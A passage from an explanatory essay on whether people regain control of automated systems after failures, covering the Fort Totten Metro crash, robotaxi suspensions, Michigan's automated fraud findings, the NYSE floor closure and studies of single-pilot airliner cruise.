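This trade scored perfectly on the measure that counts the share of actions needing a person, because a person entered the order and approved it after a warning. The approval failed to catch the error because the warning was too long to read and, presumably, because traders see many warnings that turn out not to matter. The ability to take over helped somewhat, since the person eventually stopped the sale, but by then the algorithm had sold 24 times the intended amount.

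British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They criticised the lack of a "hard block", a limit that the trader couldn't dismiss and that would have rejected the whole basket. They also found that the bank's monitoring staff had been too slow to raise the alarm. As after Knight, a person could have prevented the loss, and regulators concluded that software should have had the final say. That seems right for a mistake of this size, since no trader needs to sell $444 billion of shares. The argument is weaker for unusual orders that might be legitimate, because a fixed limit can't distinguish a mistake from a large customer's order.

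### The automated share of trading

If the accidents had sent trading back to people, the automated share of trading should have fallen, but there is no official yearly figure to check this against. The available estimates mostly count high-frequency traders and leave out other automated orders, including the one that began the flash crash. The consultancy TABB Group published the most widely quoted series, and the US Congressional Research Service gave a later estimate.

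| Year | Estimated share of US share trading | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 21% | High-frequency trading (TABB Group) |
| 2009 | About 61% | High-frequency trading (TABB Group) |
| May 2010 | 40–50% | 17 high-frequency firms only, by dollar value (Berman) |
| 2012 | About 51% | High-frequency trading (TABB Group) |
| 2016 | About 55% | High-frequency trading (Congressional Research Service) |

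Later estimates use different definitions, so the series can't be extended reliably to the present. The 2010 figure is also lower partly because it covers only 17 firms. It is still useful because Berman compared it with neighbouring days and found that the same firms had roughly the same share before and after the crash. High-frequency activity dropped considerably in the minutes after 2:45 on 6 May, but the firms returned within days.

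High-frequency firms' share of trading fell by about ten percentage points between 2009 and 2012, but the flash crash may not have been the cause. Markets were also calmer and trading volumes lower in those years, which reduced the profit from trading quickly, and competition among the fast firms had cut their margins. People were not necessarily doing more of the trading, because pension funds and fund managers were also giving more of their orders to algorithms. After 2012, estimates of the high-frequency firms' share stayed at about half or slightly more, through the years in which the NYSE gave up its manual procedure and the price bands were extended to every listed share.

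## Cases in which people did take the work back

Most of the rules that followed the flash crash and Knight's loss gave software more to do, but people took work back after some other accidents. After a subway crash in Washington, D.C., train operators drove by hand for about fifteen years. Uber and Cruise put more people in their self-driving cars after accidents. A Michigan agency returned fraud decisions to its staff after its software falsely accused at least 20,000 people. Accidents can therefore bring operators back, though only the Michigan case still looks like a reversal.

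### The crash at Fort Totten

Engineers designed Washington's Metro in the early 1970s to run trains automatically. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how the system works. Electrical circuits in the track detect each train, and the system sends the train behind it a maximum speed, which is zero if the gap is too small. Other equipment starts the trains and stops them at platforms, while an operator in the front cab watches the console and the track. In 2009, Metro expected all trains carrying passengers to run this way.

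On 22 June 2009 a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a train that had stopped on it. The system cleared the train behind, which was running automatically, to travel at 55 mph. That train hit the stopped one, and its operator and eight passengers died. Investigators found its emergency brake button pressed down. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro had devised a test that would have exposed the faulty circuit, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it.

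Metro switched every train to manual driving within days, on its own initiative. The committee that oversaw its safety had little power to enforce anything, and the federal transit agency had no legal power to oversee Metro. According to METRO Magazine, general manager John Catoe would not consider returning to automatic operation until officials had evaluated the advice of outside experts. When reporters pressed him on how long this would take, he said it could be a month, a year or two years (The Washington Times, 2009).

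The change required no new staff, because every train already had an operator. Operators took back starting, accelerating and braking, but the track circuits, which had failed, still set their speed limits. Metro separately inspected all 3,000 circuits and checked twice a day for places where the system had failed to detect a train. Manual driving therefore added a person looking ahead as a second safeguard against the same fault. It also brought risks. A safety consultant quoted by the train drivers' union BLET pointed out that the work is repetitive and that an operator may be tired or preoccupied.

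In April 2015, after years of signal work, Metro put the Red Line's eight-car trains back into automatic operation and left its six-car trains in manual (Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015)). The return did not last. In 2019, on the tenth anniversary of the crash, NBC Washington reported that the agency had no plans to resume automated operation. A general manager had promised its return the year before, but there was no timetable. An observer at that point had good reason to call this a reversal, like the historian writing in year 10 about the hypothetical chemical works.

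### Automatic trains come back

By then Metro had a stronger regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which took over safety oversight in 2019. Before Metro can carry passengers under a major change, the commission has to agree that Metro has properly identified and dealt with the hazards. In December 2024 the commission agreed to automatic operation on the Red Line, and trains began running that way on 15 December, nearly fifteen and a half years after the crash.

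The trains soon began missing their stopping points. By early April the WMSC (2025) had counted 217 station overruns on the Red Line in automatic mode and 21 in manual. These counts exaggerate the difference between the modes, because automatic trains were making most of the stops. But WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* reports only 144 overruns across the whole network in 2023, when people were driving, and the Red Line exceeded that in less than four months. The commission refused to approve automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines but let it continue on the Red Line.

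Red Line overruns then fell from 84 in the first month to 69 in the second, 46 in the third and 13 in the three weeks after that, according to *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a presentation by WMATA, the agency that runs Metro. By the agency's count, trains had stopped at the right marker in 99.98 per cent of more than 1.1 million automatic stops by 3 June, and had missed it in about 230 (WMATA (2025)).

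Metro returned to automatic operation partly by giving operators less control. It changed its instructions on when to press the button that stops a train in automatic mode, and sent staff to ride along with operators. It also deactivated a button that let operators cancel a station stop, since pressing it at the wrong moment could carry a train past the platform. On 20 May 2025 the commission approved automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) reported 25 overruns on those lines in their first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line. The other three lines followed on 15 June, a week before the sixteenth anniversary of the Fort Totten crash.

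Operators still ride in the cab, and they still drive in bad weather, during track work and when trains in both directions share one track. Otherwise they need permission to take over. The WMSC (2026) investigated an operator who switched a Red Line train to manual without permission in March 2025 and moved it without a speed command. The operator of the train struck in 2009 had also been driving manually, against Metro's expectations, because he preferred a different stopping point.

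Metro says the change has been worth it. Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) reported the agency's claims that no automatic train had passed a red signal since December 2024 and that end-to-end Red Line trips were eight minutes shorter. The claims cover only the first six months.

Metro now plans to go beyond the automation it had in 2009. In April 2026 its board approved a $913 million plan for the Red Line that includes platform doors and could let trains run with nobody in the cab. FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains* says this could begin by 2032, while Infobae's *Algunos sistemas de transporte público de EEUU están considerando operar trenes* (2026) gives 2033. The current general manager, Randy Clarke, says automation "doesn't mean less staff", and Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open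 the Doors to Automated Rail* (2026) predicts that the operator will become more of an attendant. The union, which represents about 8,500 Metro employees, fears job losses and wants Metro to repair the existing system first (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). The commission would have to approve this step too.

Washington's return to manual driving was thus a fifteen-year pause. Clarke told the Associated Press that the speed control restored in 2024 and 2025 had nothing to do with the fault that caused the collision. If he is right, the crash kept people driving by discrediting a part of the system that had worked. But the crash may not explain the whole delay. Metro had old signals to replace, and it had little reason to hurry while it was paying operators to sit in the cab anyway.

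### Uber and Cruise

Self-driving car companies face the opposite incentive, because they mainly want to save the driver's wage. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Uber had gone from two employees per test car to one the previous autumn.

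Uber suspended its tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor then barred the company from testing in his state. Uber closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people there. When it restarted automated tests in Pittsburgh that December, each car carried two employees and drove a short route at low speed. This put a second operator back in each car, but the fleet was much smaller, and Uber had replaced about 100 test drivers in Pittsburgh with 55 specialists, so it employed fewer people to watch the cars than before the crash.

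The arrangement lasted two years. In December 2020, after heavy losses, Uber sold the programme to Aurora, a company developing self-driving trucks. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although there had been no accident.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already running robotaxis with no operator on board. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit (ABC News, 2024). Regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld important details, and the company took its cars off the road nationwide. It recalled 950 vehicles for new software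 and cut a quarter of its staff, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

In 2024 Cruise began testing in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with safety drivers behind the wheel. By October, about a year after the accident, it had restarted limited driverless tests in Houston (Fortune, 2024). That December General Motors stopped funding the service, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*). The accident had made both problems worse because Cruise lost a year while its rivals kept going, but robotaxis were expensive before the accident too.

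Neither programme fits neatly into any of the four outcomes. Uber never removed the second employee from its cars, but only because it left the business. Cruise used safety drivers as a stage on the way back to driverless cars. When a company closes, nobody can find out what it would have done next. Uber should not be counted as a reversal, because leaving a failed business does not show that it changed its mind about automation.

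### Waymo's suspensions in 2026

Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, kept running without drivers through both episodes. In May 2026 it was providing 500,000 trips a week and wanted to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026)). Its main argument against putting drivers back is its claim that its cars have 13 times fewer collisions causing injury than human drivers on the same routes.

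Waymo's cars had trouble with floods and roadworks that spring. After an empty car drove onto a flooded road on 20 April, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where they could go in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In May it suspended service in Atlanta and all of Texas and stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. None of these measures put a driver back into passenger service.

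Before the May suspension, Waymo offered freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. By November it offered them in all four and in Austin, one of the Texas cities where it had stopped service entirely. The suspension was therefore a pause, after which automation expanded beyond its earlier level.

The California DMV forced the second freeway suspension. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, and its cars now use freeways only for testing, with specialists behind the wheel. The ban lasts until the company shows that it has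 corrected the problem, so Waymo's return to driverless freeway rides depends on better software.

Putting a driver in each of the 3,791 recalled cars would take about 16,000 drivers if the cars all ran around the clock, since each would need just over four people working 40-hour weeks.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. For nearly two years the system accused people of fraud without active human oversight. It went wrong partly because a fault in importing data often left it without information it needed to make a finding of fraud, according to records that the Detroit Free Press obtained and Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*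 reported on. Some innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

The failure took a long time to become visible because nothing crashed. The first sign was a backlog of appeals waiting for a judge, which passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit described by FOX 17 (2016). Local reporters followed individual cases, and that year a group of claimants filed a class action. In the autumn of 2015 the agency said that employees would start to double-check the system's findings (FOX 17, 2016). The agency itself ordered the return of human decisions, under pressure from the lawsuit and the press.

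In December 2016 a state review of some of the 53,633 cases flagged as fraud found that the system had been wrong 93 per cent of the time (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The final review, published in 2017, put the error rate at 85 per cent for cases the computer had decided alone and 44 per cent for cases in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but a decision that is wrong almost half the time is not much of a safeguard. Some of those employees may have been approving what the screen showed them, a risk Bainbridge warned of when people can't check a computer's reasoning.

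In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whom the system had wrongly accused could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to due process. That October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The ruling made unsupervised accusations a greater financial risk than they had been in 2013, which gives the agency a lasting reason to keep a person involved.

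People continued to make the decisions. A later audit, covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 99.9 per cent of them after a manual review. The software's rules still helped to close many of the 2.1 million investigations opened in the same period. About 800,000 investigations were still open, and the agency had not paid the claims in nearly 80 per cent of them. Some of these claims were surely fraudulent, since criminals widely targeted unemployment benefits during the pandemic, but honest claimants were waiting too.

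By December 2023, Michigan's reversal had lasted eight years, much longer than most companies' reversals but only half as long as Washington's operators drove by hand. The agency was then planning to replace the old system, and whether the reversal holds will depend on what the new one is allowed to decide without a person.

### What made a return possible

The cases differ in who could do the work, who could stop the automation, and who would lose money in the meantime.

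| Case | Trained people available | Outside body able to stop the automation | Competition | How long people had the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | Yes, in every cab | None in 2009; the safety commission since 2019 | None on its tracks | About 15 years, with a partial break from 2015 |
| Uber | Yes, but it laid many off | Arizona's governor, in that state | Strong | 2 years, until the sale |
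| Cruise | Yes, as test drivers | California's DMV, in that state | Strong | Under a year |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes, as test drivers | California's DMV, in that state | Strong | Since November 2026, in tests only |
| Michigan | Some | The courts, later | None | Since 2015 |

In these five cases, people who took the work back kept it longest where competition was weak. Metro and the Michigan agency are public bodies that couldn't lose their customers to a rival that kept automating. Cruise could, and General Motors said so when it gave up on Cruise. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of competition from that of other differences. Public agencies also buy new systems slowly and answer to elected politicians, and either could keep people at work for longer.

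Keeping staff on the payroll makes it cheaper to return work to people. Washington's Metro paid its operators whether they drove or monitored the automatic system, so returning to manual driving added effectively nothing to wages. Michigan had fewer staff to fall back on because its agency had reportedly shed about 400 employees, a third of its staff, around the time its automated system started. When fraud referrals multiplied during the pandemic, the agency's manual reviews came with a huge backlog. Staff also need to stay in practice. Metro's operators had occasionally driven manually before 2009, and one was doing so on the day of the crash.

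A regulator with a veto can stop automation, but neither veto in these cases restored an operator permanently. California's DMV and Washington's safety commission both asked for evidence that the automated system had become safe. Once they have that evidence, they have no grounds for refusing, so the veto only determines how long the pause lasts. A rule that requires a person no matter how good the software is would not depend on such evidence. The 1948 flight-engineer rule for American airliners worked this way.

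Every case had a working manual mode, so that can't explain why some returns lasted and others didn't, though it is probably a precondition for any return. All the cars had steering wheels, the trains had controls in the cab, and officials could read a claimant's file. Some newer robotaxis, such as those from Amazon's Zoox, have no steering wheel, so future cases may lack a manual mode. If Metro's operators become attendants who no longer drive, Metro will gradually lose the ability to return to manual driving as it did in 2009, even if the controls stay.

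### Famous cases and an unbiased sample

These cases don't show how often accidents bring people back. Flight 447, the 737 MAX, the flash crash and Knight Capital are in the record because they were famous, and the Washington, robotaxi and Michigan cases are included because people took the work back. Cases chosen by their outcome, like Rasmussen's court reports, show only that the outcome can happen.

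Uneven press coverage can greatly distort estimates of how often people take the work back. Suppose 1,000 automated systems fail and people take the work back in 50 cases, or 5 per cent. If the press reports half of those cases but only a tenth of the others, the public hears about 25 returns and 95 other failures. Someone relying on those reports would conclude that people take the work back after about 21 per cent of failures, roughly four times the true rate. Coverage could also make returns look rarer than they are, if the press reports a crash but not the decision a year later to put someone back on the night shift.

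Fame may also change the response to an accident. Nine deaths in a capital city, as at Fort Totten, bring hearings that a smaller accident doesn't. In January 1996, a Metro train failed to stop in the snow at Shady Grove, ran past the platform and hit a parked train, killing the operator. NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) found that Metro had required weekly practice in manual driving since 1988 and had dropped the requirement seven weeks before the crash. Managers also forbade manual driving except in emergencies. That night a controller asked several times to let operators drive by hand, and his superintendent refused. Shady Grove is arguably a better test than Fort Totten of whether accidents bring operators back, because management had only just taken the task away. Few people outside the industry remember it, and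 by 2009 Metro again, or still, expected all its passenger trains to run automatically.

Michigan's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. An auditor found that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported this as a 92 per cent error rate. But people who appeal are more likely to have been wrongly accused than people who don't. The state's first review was also unrepresentative, since the error rate fell from 93 per cent to 85 per cent once reviewers had checked all the cases.

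An unbiased sample would start from a list that someone compiled without knowing how each case ended. Safety regulators keep such lists. The WMSC (2025), for example, counted 42 times since January 2021 that a train or maintenance vehicle had passed a red signal, including in yards where no passenger would notice. American car-safety regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and aviation authorities log incidents as well as accidents. A researcher would define in advance what counts as a failure of automation, then draw cases at random from all the qualifying events in a set period, such as 2000 to 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so the researcher should include extra ones and give each less weight in the totals.

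For each case, the researcher would record how many people worked on the system, what authority they had and what share of actions needed them, one year before the failure and one, five, ten and fifteen years after it. Even fifteen years would have been too short for the Washington case. Systems that closed, like Cruise, would need a separate category, and cases in which people still had the task would count as unresolved, not as reversals. The researcher would also need to compare each failed system with a similar one that had not failed.

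Estimating how often people take the work back would require a fairly large sample. If they did so in 5 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. With 20 of 400, the range would narrow to roughly 3 to 8 per cent, which is precise enough to tell whether returns are rare or follow one accident in ten.

Even a good register would miss cases like Michigan's, because no safety agency records wrong letters about unemployment benefits, and the system counted each false accusation as a detected fraud. To find such failures, researchers would need people to check a sample of automated decisions, or would at least need to search court and audit records in every state that used similar software, including those where nobody sued.

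## Two studies of doing without people: a closed trading floor and single-pilot flying

Accidents seldom allow a comparison between a system whose operators have been removed and a similar one that still has them, but two recent cases come closer. In March 2020 COVID-19 closed the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange for two months while electronic trading continued. In June 2025 European researchers reported on whether an airliner with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as one with two. Because neither case began with a failure of automation, they can show what people add to an automated system but not whether an accident would bring them back.

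### An empty trading floor

The number of floor brokers, who trade on behalf of funds, financial firms and wealthy clients, fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). By then about 80 per cent of the exchange's volume was electronic. Staff of the designated market makers also worked on the floor and could run auctions by hand.

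The exchange's parent company announced the floor's closure on 18 March, after several employees had tested positive for the virus. Flanagan (2020) reported in *Trading Loses ‘Color’* an executive's claim that Monday 23 March was the first day without traders on the floor since 1792. Hurricane Sandy and the attacks of September 2001 had also closed the exchange, but Hu and Murphy (2020) point out in *Vestigial Tails?* that those closures halted all trading. This time electronic trading continued, so researchers could observe the market without the floor.

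| Period | Floor brokers | Market makers' staff | Opening and closing auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 20 March 2020 | On the floor | On the floor | Staff could run them by hand |
| 23 March to 25 May | Unable to trade | Working remotely | Electronic |
| 26 May to 16 June | Back, in reduced numbers | Working remotely | Electronic, but brokers could send orders |
| From 17 June | Back, in reduced numbers | Some back on the floor | By hand in some shares |
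| 28 December to 22 January 2021 | Restricted capacity | Working remotely | Electronic |

The market makers' staff still supervised their software from elsewhere while the floor was closed. The closure therefore tested only the value of having people on the floor, not of human supervision in general.

### Comparing NYSE shares with Nasdaq shares

Share prices had a historically steep fall in the month before the floor closed and rebounded in the weeks after. The exchange's own researchers compared the two periods and found that spreads had widened. A spread is the gap between the best available prices for buying and selling a share, so a wider one makes trading more expensive. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the empty floor from that of the pandemic, and the exchange had a commercial interest in the answer.

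Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used a difference-in-differences method to separate the effect of closing the floor from the effect of the pandemic. They compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. The pandemic affected both groups, but only the NYSE shares lost their floor traders.

Suppose that two similar companies, one on each exchange, both had an average pricing error of 10 cents before the closure. A pricing error is the distance between a share's trading price and an estimate of what it is worth. Afterwards the error is 13.4 cents for the NYSE company and 13 cents for the Nasdaq company, whose exchange did not close a floor. The method subtracts the Nasdaq company's 3-cent rise from the NYSE company's 3.4-cent rise and attributes only the remaining 0.4 cents, or 4 per cent of the original error, to the closure.

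The real results were about that size. Spreads and pricing errors both rose for the NYSE shares relative to the Nasdaq ones. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), an announcement from the University at Buffalo, which employs one of the three researchers, puts the rise in pricing errors at 2 to 6 per cent. The effect is small, but it applies to a market that trades billions of shares a day.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the floor had stayed open. That is a strong assumption for March 2020, because the NYSE lists many older industrial companies, such as Boeing and General Motors, and the pandemic may have disrupted trading in their shares differently. Matching each share with a similar one on Nasdaq reduces this problem but does not remove it.

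### What the two reopenings add

The partial reopenings provide a second test. If the pandemic explained the difference between the exchanges, that difference would have no reason to shrink on the day people returned to the floor. Each reopening also brought back different people. On 26 May, brokers returned while the market makers stayed remote and the auctions stayed electronic (NYSE, 2020). On 17 June, some market makers' staff returned and could again run auctions by hand, though Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) reported that they could not yet accept spoken bids and offers.

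From these two stages, Brogaard and colleagues inferred that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. One of them, Dominik Roesch, said the floor is also valuable because clients can give a broker some discretion over how to buy or sell. In an earlier draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the researchers found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when finding a price is least routine. They cited economic research suggesting that routine work is the easiest to automate.

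The reopenings are imperfect experiments too. Only a fraction of the traders came back, and they worked in masks behind plexiglass barriers, which must have made it harder to exchange information. The two stages were only about three weeks apart, so each provides limited data. All the evidence comes from an exceptional spring, and people on the floor might add less in a calm market, where fewer prices need judgement.

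NYSE (2020) was quicker to draw a conclusion, announcing two days after the brokers returned that the reopening had improved market quality. That was too soon to know, but how quickly customers came back is informative. On 27 May, the second day, orders placed through floor brokers made up 30 per cent of closing auction volume.

### The closing auction without brokers

Hu and Murphy studied that auction and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The auction sets each share's official price for the day, which funds use to value their holdings. During the years they studied, most traders had to commit their orders to the NYSE's auction by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel a special type of order until ten seconds before the market closed at 4:00. The exchange published running estimates of the price and volume, but left the brokers' orders out of them until 3:55.

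The estimates were therefore poor. Between 2011 and 2018, the volume that the NYSE published before 3:55 was 58 per cent of what eventually traded, compared with 98 per cent on Nasdaq. In one in six auctions, the balance between buyers and sellers reversed either when the brokers' orders appeared or in the final minute.

When the floor closed, these special orders disappeared and the estimates improved. The volume published at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 per cent of the final figure. The gap between the estimated and final prices fell by about 31 per cent, or about 106 basis points (just over 1 per cent of the share price). Hu and Murphy measured these changes relative to Nasdaq, much as Brogaard and colleagues did. All the improvements disappeared once the brokers returned.

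### Can both studies be right?

The two studies conflict most directly about the end of the trading day, when the early draft by Brogaard and colleagues found the floor especially useful. This is partly because they measured different things. Hu and Murphy's clearest results are about how well the published information predicted the auction's outcome. That information was almost certain to improve once nobody could add orders that it left out. A trader may know sooner how the auction will end and still get a worse price, or fail to trade.

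There are some signs that this happened. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, says on its podcast page *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* that market makers' manual work had typically ensured that leftover orders were filled, and that more orders went unfilled while the floor was shut. SIFMA presented this as its understanding, not as a count. Hu and Murphy, by contrast, read the smaller imbalance between buyers and sellers as a sign that more people were getting their orders filled. Jegadeesh and Wu (2022), in *Closing auctions*, found that NYSE auctions had more depth than Nasdaq's, so they could absorb large orders better. A fund with a large order could therefore prefer the floor while a small investor did better without it.

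This doesn't settle everything, because Hu and Murphy also had evidence about closing prices. About two-thirds of the price movement in the NYSE's closing auction reversed by the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq, so the NYSE auction had often pushed prices away from their proper level. The journal version of *Vestigial Tails?* treats the floor's closure as support for the view that the brokers' late orders caused these reversals.

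Hu and Murphy suggest another way both findings could hold. Some of the brokers belong to firms that are also market makers, and those firms must quote narrow spreads all day, which can be unprofitable. Their special access to the closing auction may partly subsidize that duty. Without the floor, the firms would lose the subsidy, so the auction would improve while trading during the rest of the day would get worse.

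The closure removed the brokers' skill and their trading privileges on the same day, so it can't show how much each contributed. An exchange could test this by giving electronic traders the right to send late orders too. If the brokers' advantage came from what they hear and see on the floor, it should persist.

### Why the floor shrank anyway

Even if Brogaard and colleagues are right that the floor is useful, it may have too few brokers. When brokers make prices more accurate, everyone who trades the share benefits, but only the brokers' own clients pay them. The few hundred brokers who remained in 2020 were there because their clients found them worth the fee, so their number is little evidence of how many the market as a whole could use.

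The NYSE has a financial reason to keep floor brokers. Hu and Murphy estimated that the higher fees on brokers' closing orders brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. The exchange reopened its floor as soon as it thought it could do so safely, years before the research by Brogaard and colleagues appeared in a journal, so evidence about market quality is very unlikely to have been its only reason for reopening.

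Customers don't always lose when people leave a market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange closed the pits where traders had bought and sold livestock futures face to face. In *The End of an Era*, Gousgounis and Onur (2024) found that the pits' customers faced lower costs overall after the closure. These customers' electronic orders became faster and more expensive on average because the large, urgent orders they had previously sent to the pits moved to the electronic market, and such orders cost more wherever they trade.

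### One pilot awake and one asleep

European rules require two pilots on an airliner, so airlines can't try out smaller crews with passengers on board. EASA says the industry is already developing technology for one pilot to fly a large passenger aircraft in cruise, and manufacturers approached the agency about two ideas. In the first, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations or solo cruise, two pilots would fly the take-off and landing together but take turns alone at the controls in between while the other slept. The second, more ambitious idea is a single pilot for the whole flight.

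Solo cruise is proposed mainly for long-haul flights. These often carry a third or fourth pilot, as flight 447 did, so that the crew can rest in turns. Solo cruise could make the extra pilots unnecessary.

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether solo cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit throughout. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), the researchers first described how a normal crew works, dividing its tasks into coordination, control of the aircraft, management of the flight path and emergencies. They then went through about 25 scenarios, such as a fuel leak, a thunderstorm ahead or a passenger falling ill, and asked what would change if one pilot was asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator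 experiments.

The researchers asked whether each thing the second pilot does had a replacement, but manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems that might provide one. This method is good at finding problems but not at measuring them, and the researchers did not calculate how many more accidents solo cruise would cause.

### What happened in the simulators

In one of the experiments, pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator on a long flight from Munich to Cape Verde. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, wanted to know whether a pilot could deal with an emergency just after waking. People are often groggy and think poorly in the minutes after sleep, which researchers call sleep inertia.

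The crews arrived at three in the morning. At half past six the copilot went to sleep in the cockpit, wearing electrodes that recorded his sleep, while the captain flew alone. For three of the crews, an airport closure interrupted the rest after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours of rest and had the same fire 40 minutes later, when the copilot was fully awake.

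The two groups did not differ in how quickly they dealt with the fire. But one of the three woken copilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did all the work alone, with more effort. The researchers had planned to test ten crews in both conditions, but they struggled to recruit pilots and tested only five crews, each in one condition.

With only five crews, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Even if all three woken crews had been slower than both rested crews, chance alone would have produced that order one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose which three of five crews are slowest. The result is reassuring about one fire on one morning, but it doesn't show that sleep inertia is harmless.

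The experiment's findings about the captains are more worrying. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Arriving at three in the morning surely contributed, though long-haul pilots often work at that hour. The captains also reported feeling bored.

The other experiment used an Airbus A350 simulator to see how a lone pilot would handle failures and medical emergencies. When they learned that a passenger was ill, some pilots called their colleague back early, and they had a lighter workload than those who waited. One lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the mistake was discovered only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This single case can't show how often such errors happen, but it is a clear example of a second pilot helping to catch one.

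### The hazards, and what would have to replace the second pilot

Pilot incapacitation is the best documented of the hazards. In a 1971 study, pilots simulated a subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. The European researchers adopted this as the standard any automatic detector would have to meet, and found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Pilots would probably find devices that record brain or heart activity too intrusive to accept.

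Much depends on how often pilots are impaired. About 6,300 pilots answered the project's survey, and 4,161 of them provided information on the subject. On average, they had noticed signs of subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, or on about one ten-hour flight in fifty. The figure is probably not representative. Pilots who had seen such cases may have been more likely to answer, and the survey did not define the term, so the answers include ordinary exhaustion. But the figure also leaves out cases that the pilots did not notice.

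Some of the other hazards involve timing. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people on board can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Sleep inertia can last for up to 35 minutes, whereas flight 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. A lone pilot could not leave the seat during the solo period of about two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

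| Hazard | What the second pilot does now | What would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | Notices, then takes over | A detector as quick and accurate as a colleague, and an aircraft that stays safe until the other pilot arrives |
| Fatigue and drowsiness | Keeps the other pilot alert | Continuous monitoring of alertness, with visits from cabin crew as a supplement |
| Sleep inertia | Is already awake | Rules on what a pilot may do after waking, and displays that summarise what happened during the rest |
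| Mistakes | Checks actions and decisions | An equally good automatic check, which the researchers did not find |
| Toilet breaks | Takes the controls | A safe way for the lone pilot to leave the seat |
| Equipment failures | Shares the work | An autopilot that survives the failure, with step-by-step guidance and automatic calculations |

Visits from cabin crew show why these replacements are difficult. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would notice a collapsed pilot, but only at the next visit. The attendant would be less likely to notice a pilot who was confused but still talking, particularly if the questions were the same each time. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew at all.

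In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This means that nobody has shown solo cruise to be as safe as flying with two pilots, though nobody has necessarily shown it to be more dangerous either. The industry can therefore overcome this obstacle by producing the missing evidence.

### One pilot for the whole flight

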